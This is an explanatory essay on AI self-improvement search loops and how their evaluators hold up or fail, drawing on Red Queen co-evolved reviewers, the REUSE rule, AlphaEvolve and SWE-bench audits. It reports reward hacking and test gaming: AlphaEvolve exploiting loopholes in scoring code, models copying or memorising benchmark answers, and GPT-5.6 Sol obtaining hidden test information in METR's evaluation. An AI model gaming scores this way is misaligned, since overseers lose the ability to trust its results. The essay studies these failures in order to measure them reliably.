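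Iacob and colleagues also ran the search without erasing outdated scores, as a check. The ranking of agents then hardly changed after a replacement, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings. Replacements eventually stopped as outdated scores accumulated.

The same design works for proofs, where human grades on existing proofs provide the labels. In coding, tests can score the coder directly, so a learned code reviewer adds a second score. The search averages the scores for the different roles in a workspace, so it also rewards agents that contain a good reviewer.

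### Results against a fixed evaluator

The baseline combines the Huxley search with the editable improver from *Hyperagents* and keeps its evaluators frozen. In each case below, the final scores come from work that the search did not use.

| Task | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator | Size of test | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed | 28 tasks | Tests |
| Polyglot | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed | 166 tasks | Tests |
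| Paper writing | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | 100 papers per writer | Four AI reviewers |
| Proof writing | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | 20 problems | Three AI graders |

The coding results have the most dependable scores but the smallest differences between the two kinds of search. The scores were 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE, from one search of each kind, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot, where the Red Queen search also used fewer tokens. Differences this small could easily be luck. Both searches more clearly improved on the ordinary harness. With that harness, GPT-6 Astra passed 68.8% of the DeepSWE tasks at low reasoning effort and 83.0% at high effort. The Red Queen harness nearly matched the high-effort score at low effort.

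It's also doubtful that a better code reviewer produced the DeepSWE gain. The system had replaced its reviewer three times before it generated the winning coder, but the reviewers up to that point accepted nearly every patch, whether or not the patch passed the tests. One of them wrote a checklist from the task description before it saw the patch, much like Zhou's judge that answers first. Only the last reviewer rejected most failing patches, and it took over after the system had generated the winning coder.

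The reviewer role may have helped indirectly. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code changes altered parts that the coder and reviewer share, so work on the reviewer may also have improved the coder. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from luck.

The difference in paper writing is much larger, and extra computing doesn't explain it. The writer with a 40.5% acceptance rate took about five times as many search tokens as the baseline writer, but another Red Queen writer reached 38.8% with almost the same number of tokens as the baseline. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen run, and without it the acceptance rates would be 43.7% for the top Red Queen writer and 25.7% for the baseline. Even the baseline's own reviewer accepted more of the Red Queen writer's papers, 86 of 100 compared with 64 of the baseline's.

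But no person judged the papers. All four reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, the same model that wrote the papers, and differed only in their prompts and code. Zhou's experiments showed that wrong answers that fool one model tend to fool other models too, and these reviewers all used the same one. The result shows that the writer became better at satisfying GPT-5.5 under several sets of instructions, but it doesn't show whether the papers improved.

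The proof result is weaker. At roughly matched cost, the Red Queen prover scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. A later prover scored 4.33, but it had an advantage because one of its graders came from the same run. The other two graders gave it 4.03, compared with 3.60 for the baseline and 4.08 for a human-designed system for Olympiad problems. The test had only 20 problems, too few to establish any of these differences.

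Iacob and colleagues also ran a more targeted control on proofs, in which the search could edit both the prover and the grader but always used the same grader to guide it. The full Red Queen method scored 3.60 against 3.05 for this control, with wide, overlapping intervals. Its best grader agreed exactly with human grades on 67.3% of proofs, against 65.7% for the control's best grader. Much of the improvement in grading therefore seems to come from letting the search edit the grader's code, and using each better grader to guide the search seems to add little.

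An evaluator can also change without a learned judge. In a robotics experiment, agents wrote reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and some of the later trials put obstacles in its path. The final test was jumping, which the search had never scored. All five searches with obstacles produced robots that could jump, compared with three of five without them. The sample is small, but the experiment included repeated runs and a measured outcome.

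### Correcting a reviewer that favours AI writing

The baseline's best reviewer matched human decisions on 88% of test papers, more than any reviewer from the Red Queen run. But it showed self-preference, the bias of language-model judges towards their own writing, and accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones.

To counter this bias, the Red Queen system collects the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted into an adversarial pool. It then scores later challengers as follows:

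score = ½ × (human-accepted papers it accepts) + ¼ × (human-rejected papers it rejects) + ¼ × (pool papers it rejects)

Each term is a share, so a reviewer can score well only if it rejects much of the pool and still largely agrees with the human decisions. The reviewer that won under this rule accepted 32% of human papers and 29–31% of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its instructions, which required a clear contribution, sound methods and supported claims, had appeared early in the search, so the pool changed which of the existing lineages the search favored.

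The correction made the reviewer stricter with human papers too. The old reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 test papers that people had accepted and 4 of the 50 that they had rejected. The new one accepted 31 of the first group and 1 of the second, so accuracy fell from 84% to 80%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the quality of the AI-written papers, which nobody assessed. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good. Every paper in the pool also counts as a mistake by the previous reviewer, though some may have deserved acceptance.

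DeepSWE shows why this could matter, because tests reveal which patches were correct. One of the earlier code reviewers accepted 92% of the patches it saw, and only 25 of the 201 patches failed the tests, so about seven in eight of the patches it accepted were correct. Selecting a new reviewer partly for rejecting patches that the earlier one accepted could therefore favor reviewers that reject correct patches. The final code reviewer did accept only 35% of correct patches, though the pool may not be the main reason.

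### How far an evaluator can improve beyond its labels

Replacing the evaluator can remove one kind of limit on improvement. In a smaller experiment, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, so the search could no longer identify better ones. A stricter reviewer makes those papers distinguishable again.

Still, every replacement depends on a fixed set of outside labels. Iacob and colleagues prove that if the system checks each candidate evaluator on all N labels, and all labels count equally, every new evaluator must get at least one more label right than the last, so there can be at most N replacements. If the system instead estimates accuracy, and each estimate can be wrong by three points, a new evaluator may be up to six points worse than the old one.

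Once an evaluator matches every label, the labels can't show that another evaluator is better. Some labels will also be wrong. The NeurIPS committees disagreed so often that an automated reviewer that agreed perfectly with one committee's decisions would have learned its arbitrary choices as well as its standards.

Labels can still help in judging work outside the labelled set. In the DeepSWE results, choosing reviewers by their record on labelled patches produced one that was better, though still not good, at judging patches from the search itself. On 337 patches that both the final reviewer and an earlier one had judged, the final reviewer accepted 19% of the failing patches, while the earlier reviewers accepted 85%. It also accepted fewer of the correct patches, 47% compared with 89%. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 0.64, compared with 0.52 for the earlier reviewers and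 0.5 for random guessing.

But the labelled patches also came from frontier models attempting similar tasks. The paper reviewers learned from human papers and then had to judge AI-written ones, for which no correct verdicts existed. If the AI writers produced papers better than any in the labelled set, or flawed in ways that human papers seldom are, the system couldn't measure whether a new reviewer judged them more accurately than the old one.

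Iacob and colleagues recognise this limit. They write that a good set of labels keeps the evaluator accurate but confines it to the boundary that the labels draw, and that any further gain must come from an added objective such as the adversarial pool. The pool only pushes the evaluator towards rejecting AI-written papers and adds no information about which of them are good. Fresh human verdicts on recent papers would supply that information. The method allows people to add these between epochs, but the pace of improvement would then depend partly on how quickly they could review the papers.

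### Reusing the same test data

Even correct labels become less reliable guides when a loop uses them many times. Some changes score higher by luck, so a loop can appear to make progress without any real improvements. Later proposals also depend on earlier results, so the search may drift towards changes that suit these particular test questions. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons don't cover this drift, because they assume that candidates were chosen independently of the test data.

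*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE, which withholds all test scores from the search and reports only which candidate, if any, replaced the current system.

For a pass/fail benchmark, the rule counts the tasks that the candidate passes and the current system fails (wins), and those where the reverse happens (losses). If the candidate is no better, each disagreement is at best a coin toss in its favour. Someone tossing a fair coin 100 times would get 60 or more heads 2.8% of the time, so 60 wins and 40 losses would be fairly strong evidence of improvement in a single comparison. A loop makes many comparisons, so REUSE sets a much lower allowance for error in each one:

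δ = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

Here α is the acceptable chance of any false promotion in the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of promotions so far and K is the number of candidates per round. The weights w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] divide α across rounds and promotion counts. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had promotions. Multiplying C(t − 1, p) by K^p gives the number of possible promotion histories, and the remaining factor of K accounts for the candidates in the current round.

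REUSE accounts for repeated use of the test set by counting the possible histories of promotions. The search learns about the test set only through past promotions, so each possible history determines the next proposal, regardless of the test questions. An ordinary statistical test is therefore valid for each of those proposals. REUSE sets aside enough of its error budget to cover every history that could have occurred.

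With eight candidates per round and α = 5%, the allowance shrinks from 0.16% in the first round to about one in 77 trillion by round 50, after three promotions. The improvement needed to pass grows much more slowly, because it depends on the square root of the allowance's logarithm. If there are 2,000 test tasks and two systems disagree on a tenth of them, the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect rises from about 2.7 percentage points to 5.7. Four times as many tasks would halve both figures.

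In return, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the wider population of tasks. The guarantee requires that the test tasks are a random sample from that population and that the search receives no information about the test results except the promotion decisions. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of rules, the standard of evidence has to rise at a similar rate to stop a proposer from eventually forcing a false promotion.

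They tested REUSE on a program that classifies forest cover from tabular data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the team repeated this 30 times for each method and size of test set. A separate set of 50,000 examples served as the audit. These are the results with 2,000 test examples:

| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain (percentage points) |
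|---|---|---|---|
| Best score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Population search ("Elite") | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Significance test at 5% each time | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error budget split evenly | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

The share of promotions that were false fell from as much as 20.7% under the population search to zero under REUSE. An ordinary significance test achieved most of that drop without the full theory, leaving only four false promotions. Splitting the error budget evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false promotions, but it greatly reduced the gains. With 10,000 test examples, that reduction almost disappeared, and the even split gained 6.90 points to REUSE's 7.19. Looser tests can't fully explain why REUSE gained more with 2,000 examples, because its tests are stricter than the even split's except early in a run.

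False promotions did little damage in this experiment. Keeping the best score led to about one false promotion in five. REUSE made promotions more trustworthy, but the final system was no better. The test set overstated the gain from keeping the best score by only 0.43 points. Earlier studies of reused image-recognition and competition benchmarks also found less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. REUSE might matter more where a bad change does lasting harm, for example by damaging the part of the system that proposes later changes.

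REUSE also takes the scoring as given. If a test suite accepts programs that copy expected answers, the rule can certify that a new version will score higher on further tasks whose tests have the same weakness. The rule controls errors from a limited sample of tasks, but not the bias of a learned judge.

Using the rule to choose a paper reviewer would require more labels than the Red Queen experiments had. A challenger in the first round would have to correct at least 11 of the current reviewer's mistakes without making any new ones, assuming eight challengers, α = 5% and half of each allowance reserved for estimating the size of the gain. On 100 labelled papers, that is a gain of 11 percentage points. On 1,000 papers, it would be about one point, but people would have to label the other 900. The Red Queen search would also have to stop using scores on those papers to decide which agents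 to develop further.

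## Search systems with exact or executable scores

A learned reviewer needs human labels because nobody can compute a paper's quality. In parts of mathematics and computing, a short program can calculate the score directly, for example by counting the links in a network or timing code. A search loop with such a score can test thousands or millions of proposals without human labels, so these loops give the best indication of how far search can go with a good evaluator.

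### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Suppose a mathematician wants a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. The traditional method starts with a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that help. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, instead searches through programs that build mathematical objects. A language model rewrites a short Python function, a computer runs it, and the evaluator scores the result. Many of the best mathematical objects can be built by short programs, so this search may favour them over irregular objects that fall just short.

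FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. But it could change only 10 to 20 lines of code, needed millions of samples from a small language model, and optimised a single score that took at most 20 minutes to compute. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files in any programming language and optimise several scores at once. It needs only thousands of samples and can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

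In their experiments, two Gemini 2.0 models wrote the mutations, each made up of a passage of code to find and its replacement. The evaluator runs the easiest tests first, which limits the computation used on hopeless programs. To keep the search from settling on one idea too early, the database divides programs into populations and keeps the best program of each type. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives code length and complexity as examples of traits that can define a type.

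Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. In most cases, each program in the database was itself a search method, with perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model could then lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

A good evaluator can partly make up for a weak proposer. On one problem about functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong language model with one whose output cost about a thirtieth as much. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat the reported results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks.

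### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The standard method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method can be applied twice to 4 × 4 matrices by treating each one as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a general method of this kind with fewer, except in an arithmetic with only two numbers. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 that works for real and complex numbers.

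A method of this kind multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and does this 48 times. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the 48 products. If u, v and w are the weights in these three sums, the method is correct exactly when

u₁(i)v₁(j)w₁(k) + … + u₄₈(i)v₄₈(j)w₄₈(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every entry i of the first matrix, j of the second and k of the answer. T is 1 if the product of entries i and j belongs in entry k, and 0 otherwise. Each matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. Weights that satisfy them all give the right answer for every pair of matrices, including those that nobody has tried.

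Weights can come extremely close to satisfying such equations even when no exact solution with so few multiplications exists. The evaluator therefore rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, which removes numerical error from the check. The evolving programs were optimisers that searched for weights. Each program's score was the lowest number of multiplications it achieved, along with the share of random starts that achieved it. The share matters because the number of multiplications seldom changes, and an optimiser that reaches 49 multiplications more often is a better starting point than one that reached it by luck.

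This is about as good as a development score can be, because the equations cover every case, the number of multiplications is exactly what the researchers wanted to reduce, and anyone can check the answer without trusting Google. Running time, however, also depends on additions and on moving data. Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2%, and the saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with about a million rows, ten levels of blocks would save 19%.

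### What the score covers in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. In 11 dimensions, for example, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 spheres so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

Most of these scores cover only half of a problem. In the problem about functions, mathematicians want the exact value of a constant that was known to lie between 1.28 and about 1.51. Any valid function proves an upper limit on the constant, so a search can lower that limit, and AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.5053. Raising the lower limit requires an argument about all possible functions, which testing functions one by one can't provide.

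Georgiev and colleagues looked for general formulas for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in number systems based on a prime number. The evaluator averaged the size of each construction over many primes, but success on those doesn't prove that a formula works for infinitely many. In three dimensions, one AI system wrote a proof and another turned it into a formal proof that a proof checker accepted. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for the second system to formalize, so the researchers checked it by hand.

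"Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale" concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too long, and is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea. It also works best when the score reflects small improvements. In a problem that asked for cylinders that all touch one another, counting the touching pairs gave the search little guidance. The search became faster and more successful when the researchers scored the distances between cylinders instead.

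Human advice could improve results even when the score was correct. On one problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the researchers told it that a much smaller one existed. It then immediately began to find much better ones and eventually matched the known result.

### Data centres, kernels and the gain to AI development

Google's data centres run many jobs on shared machines. A machine that has run out of processors can't accept another job, however much memory it has free. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to rank the machines that could take each new job. In the rule it found, c is the fraction of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory:

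priority = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 16 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.25 and its priority is −2.5. Machine B has 8 processors and 64 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.125 and its priority is −4.875. The job goes to A, which has the higher priority. Placing it on B would have left 4 processors and 56 gigabytes of memory free, and much of that memory might never have been used.

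The development score came from a simulator that replayed past workloads and could have been misleading. The researchers then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect on the real machines, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The rule couldn't send a job to an unsuitable machine, because it ranked only machines that the existing scheduler had found able to run the job.

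In another search, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel used to train Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. AlphaEvolve changed how the kernel divides large matrices into tiles and measured its running time on real chips. The resulting kernel was 23% faster on average than the expert-tuned one, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of several months.

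Here a search loop directly sped up the development of the models it runs on, but the effect was small. The figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. The saving in engineers' time is larger, if they have other useful work to do.

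Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had also helped to design Google's next generation of AI chips, and that a change to the Spanner database had cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Digital Today adds that a search for better rules on what to keep in fast memory took two days instead of months. These are the companies' own figures. Klarna's gain is much larger than the 1% for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training heavily.

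### An unattended training loop

Faster kernels make training cheaper without changing what a model learns. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works on the learning itself by automating post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training that improves its behaviour with selected examples or rewards. The system ran for several weeks without human intervention on Nvidia's Nemotron, a model with 30 billion parameters.

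It was competing in a public contest on logic puzzles, in which the solver must work out a hidden rule and apply it. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-checked training code. One reran the original recipe to measure noise, while the other seven tried changes to the data, training schedule and other settings. A separate agent then used the results to rewrite the instructions for the next round. Only these instructions carried over, since every round returned to the original code and model.

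| Round | Development score | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The loop raised the score from 0.80, for the human-written starting code, to 0.86 for the final model. The top human entry scored 0.87. The final model ranked 8th of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In round 3, the development score clearly stopped tracking quality. The agents had found that equation puzzles were the model's weakest area and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall development score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. When an agent then gave these puzzles less weight in training, the development score for them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The instructions for round 4 therefore called for changes that might lower the development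 score but improve the leaderboard score.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the loop changed what it counted as evidence, but that seems generous. The system's permanent instructions, which it could not edit, already required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use any gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the development score. The system applied this rule well, but it didn't have to work out which score to trust.

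The leaderboard isn't an independent test either, because the system used its scores after every round to choose the next steps. Some of the last point or two may come from this selection. Human entrants could also adjust their models to the leaderboard, so the comparison with them is less biased than the score itself. The result comes from a single campaign. The system also post-trained Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there were no human results to compare them with.

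Exact scores don't guarantee progress like this. In *AutoTrainess* (2026), AI agents post-trained four small models, which then attempted a mathematics contest with numerical answers. Versions post-trained by the models' own developers solved 29.2% of the problems on average. The agents' versions averaged between 0% and 3.3%, depending on the agent and its tools, and the models averaged 1.7% before any post-training. The answers were easy to check, so the obstacle must have been the agents' training methods or the resources available to them.

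### Loopholes in scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve sometimes raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring code instead of finding a better mathematical object. Such flaws could arise when the code tested a condition only at selected points although it had to hold everywhere, or when the code relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

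Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks its value at every multiple of 0.001. The function −sin²(1000πx) is zero at all of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. If negative values improve the score, a long search will tend to find functions that dip below zero between the test points, even if nobody intends it, and a finer grid only makes the dips narrower.

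A mathematician can close this loophole by also limiting how steep the function may be. If its slope is never steeper than L and neighboring test points are a distance h apart, the function can't fall more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest test point. Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every test point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. The evaluator will reject some valid functions, but in a search for a record that is usually better than accepting an invalid one.

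It is unclear how much work such repairs take. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a typical problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. These accounts could both be true if most problems are quick to set up once someone has learned how, but a few need repeated repair.

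### Test suites that reject correct code

Mathematicians can often specify exactly what they want, but programmers usually rely on tests written for another purpose. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine, consists of 500 faults that people fixed in real Python projects. A model receives a description of each fault, and its repair passes if it satisfies the tests that accompanied the human fix.

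OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by asking software engineers to remove bad tasks from a larger set, with three experts reviewing each task. Two years later, OpenAI recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of those tasks had serious flaws.

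The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular implementation. In one case the tests called a new function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The audit covered only tasks that were hard for models, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. If all the other tasks were sound, the highest score a model could get by writing correct code, without guessing the hidden requirements, would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time.

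Models could still score above the ceiling by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on knowledge of a later release of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. A loop that used such a benchmark as its development score would discard good repairs and favour whatever helped a model recall or guess the expected ones. The tests also don't measure whether a repair is fit to merge into the project, so one that passes may not be.

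OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. It later audited that one too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. NeuronFeed reports 731 public tasks, which would mean about 220 are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied existing solutions instead of solving the tasks.

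Broken tasks do less harm if every model fails them, because they lower all the scores equally and don't change the ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when some models pass them by memorizing or copying answers.

### Three scores for one model

Copying can distort a measurement even when the tests are sound. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

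METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model itself works, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimated the horizon from how often the model completed each of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

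METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

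| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because a strong model passes most of the short tasks, so its horizon depends on the long ones. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of these long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes puts the 50% point far beyond the longest task in the set, where METR can only extrapolate.

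METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. But it would be too high if METR failed to notice some of the cheating. To judge the model's ability, METR relied instead on the general trend and on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

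This is an adversarial Goodhart failure. GPT-5.6 Sol was not in a search loop here, so nothing in the test had selected for cheating. A loop that selected on the raw pass rate would have made cheating more common.

### Why some scores held up

These scores are only loosely comparable. AlphaEvolve deliberately searched for solutions that scored well on its evaluators, whereas SWE-bench Verified lost its value partly because models had seen its answers in training. Companies also have more reason to publish successful searches than failed ones. Still, the scores that remained reliable differ from the others in ways that fit the theory.

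The checks differ most importantly in how much of the goal they cover. A complete check doesn't have to be secret. The 4,096 equations for 4 × 4 matrices are public, and knowing them doesn't help anyone pass with a wrong answer. The tests in SWE-bench cover only part of what makes a repair correct and also include requirements that a correct repair doesn't have to meet, so a model that knows the tests has a large advantage.

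A complete check may be too slow to run on every candidate. When AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, a kernel for the central operation in modern language models, the evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs. Random inputs can miss a rare error, so human experts confirmed that the final version, which was 32% faster, was correct for all inputs. Because people did this slower check only at the end, the search could run the quick one thousands of times. If the final version had failed, they would have had to fix the quick check and search again.

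Engineers can also reduce what the evaluator has to check by limiting what the search may change. The tiling rule for the Gemini kernel affected the kernel's speed but not its mathematical operation, so the evaluator only had to measure speed.

An incomplete check needs to be inaccessible to the proposer. For the Gemini kernel, the researchers reserved half of the matrix shapes for a final test. This separation failed for the coding benchmarks, which came from public projects whose fixes ended up in training data, and in METR's environment, where GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the tests. Separation also weakens with repeated use, as it did with the leaderboard in the Nemotron contest.

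Most incomplete checks will eventually need repair, but someone has to notice the fault first. In mathematics this is often easy, because a researcher can inspect a suspiciously good construction and add the missing condition. The faults in SWE-bench Verified took far more work to find. OpenAI's engineers carried out at least 828 reviews to audit 138 tasks, after more than 5,000 reviews to create the benchmark. Even perfect tests would not have solved the problem that models had already learned the published answers. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, and in one of its newer benchmarks trained reviewers grade the results, which it acknowledges takes a lot of resources.

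## Case studies of work that is hard to score

A search loop may make poor progress on research, laboratory science or large software projects because its evaluator can't tell good candidates from bad ones, or because its proposer never produces a good one. A better evaluator would help mainly in the first case. Most experiments on hard-to-score work test whether AI systems can do it, and provide less evidence about why the systems fail. The best clues are usually in the details, such as what the system's own reviewers noticed and how the system responded.

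### AI research graded by people who had already done it

Finding someone qualified to grade an AI system's research is hard. Conference reviewers are overworked, and the NeurIPS consistency experiments showed that they often disagree. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems with a method they call shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, give it to an AI agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade what the agent writes. The authors have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up their answer.

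Researchers took two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables of data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for renting graphics processors, its own virtual computer and web access. The researchers stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft.

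The original authors scored the papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses also resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were disappointing, and settled on less ambitious claims. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called its reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their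 model credit unspent.

### Faults that the AI reviewers found

A subagent graded each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the paper itself and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

The AI reviewer also made many of the experts' main criticisms. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the five traits it studied. The AI reviewer had already called them hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case". Nguyen objected that the failure of six hand-designed statistics in the other paper doesn't show that every statistic would fail, which the AI reviewer had also pointed out.

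Both agents failed mainly as proposers, since they had the decisive criticisms before they submitted their papers. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting. Neither agent started again from a new idea, although each could have launched a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts.

The evaluators contributed to the problem. Their reviews listed serious and trivial faults side by side, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The reviews usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected without hesitation, which may have suggested that one more revision would be enough. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts when the other reviewing tools were far more critical, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. An agent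 that can choose which reviewer to believe will tend to choose one that errs in its favour, much as a search loop picks candidates that its judge overrates.

Fifteen rejections don't show that the AI reviewer was accurate, either. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Measuring its accuracy would require testing it on good papers too, as Iacob and colleagues did with their paper reviewers. To guide a search loop, the reviewer would also have to identify the better of two bad drafts, and rejecting both doesn't do that.

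The team repeated the second question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same problems. This agent found a real dataset in which the distribution had shifted, whereas the earlier agents had mostly used artificial data. But it spent all its credit in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

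Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team released the reviews and many of the logs so that others could check its interpretation. The task may also have pushed the agents towards weak papers, since they had to submit something and had no option to report failure. A person in that position might well write up a negative result too, though probably not with four days left.

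### Judging an idea before running the experiment

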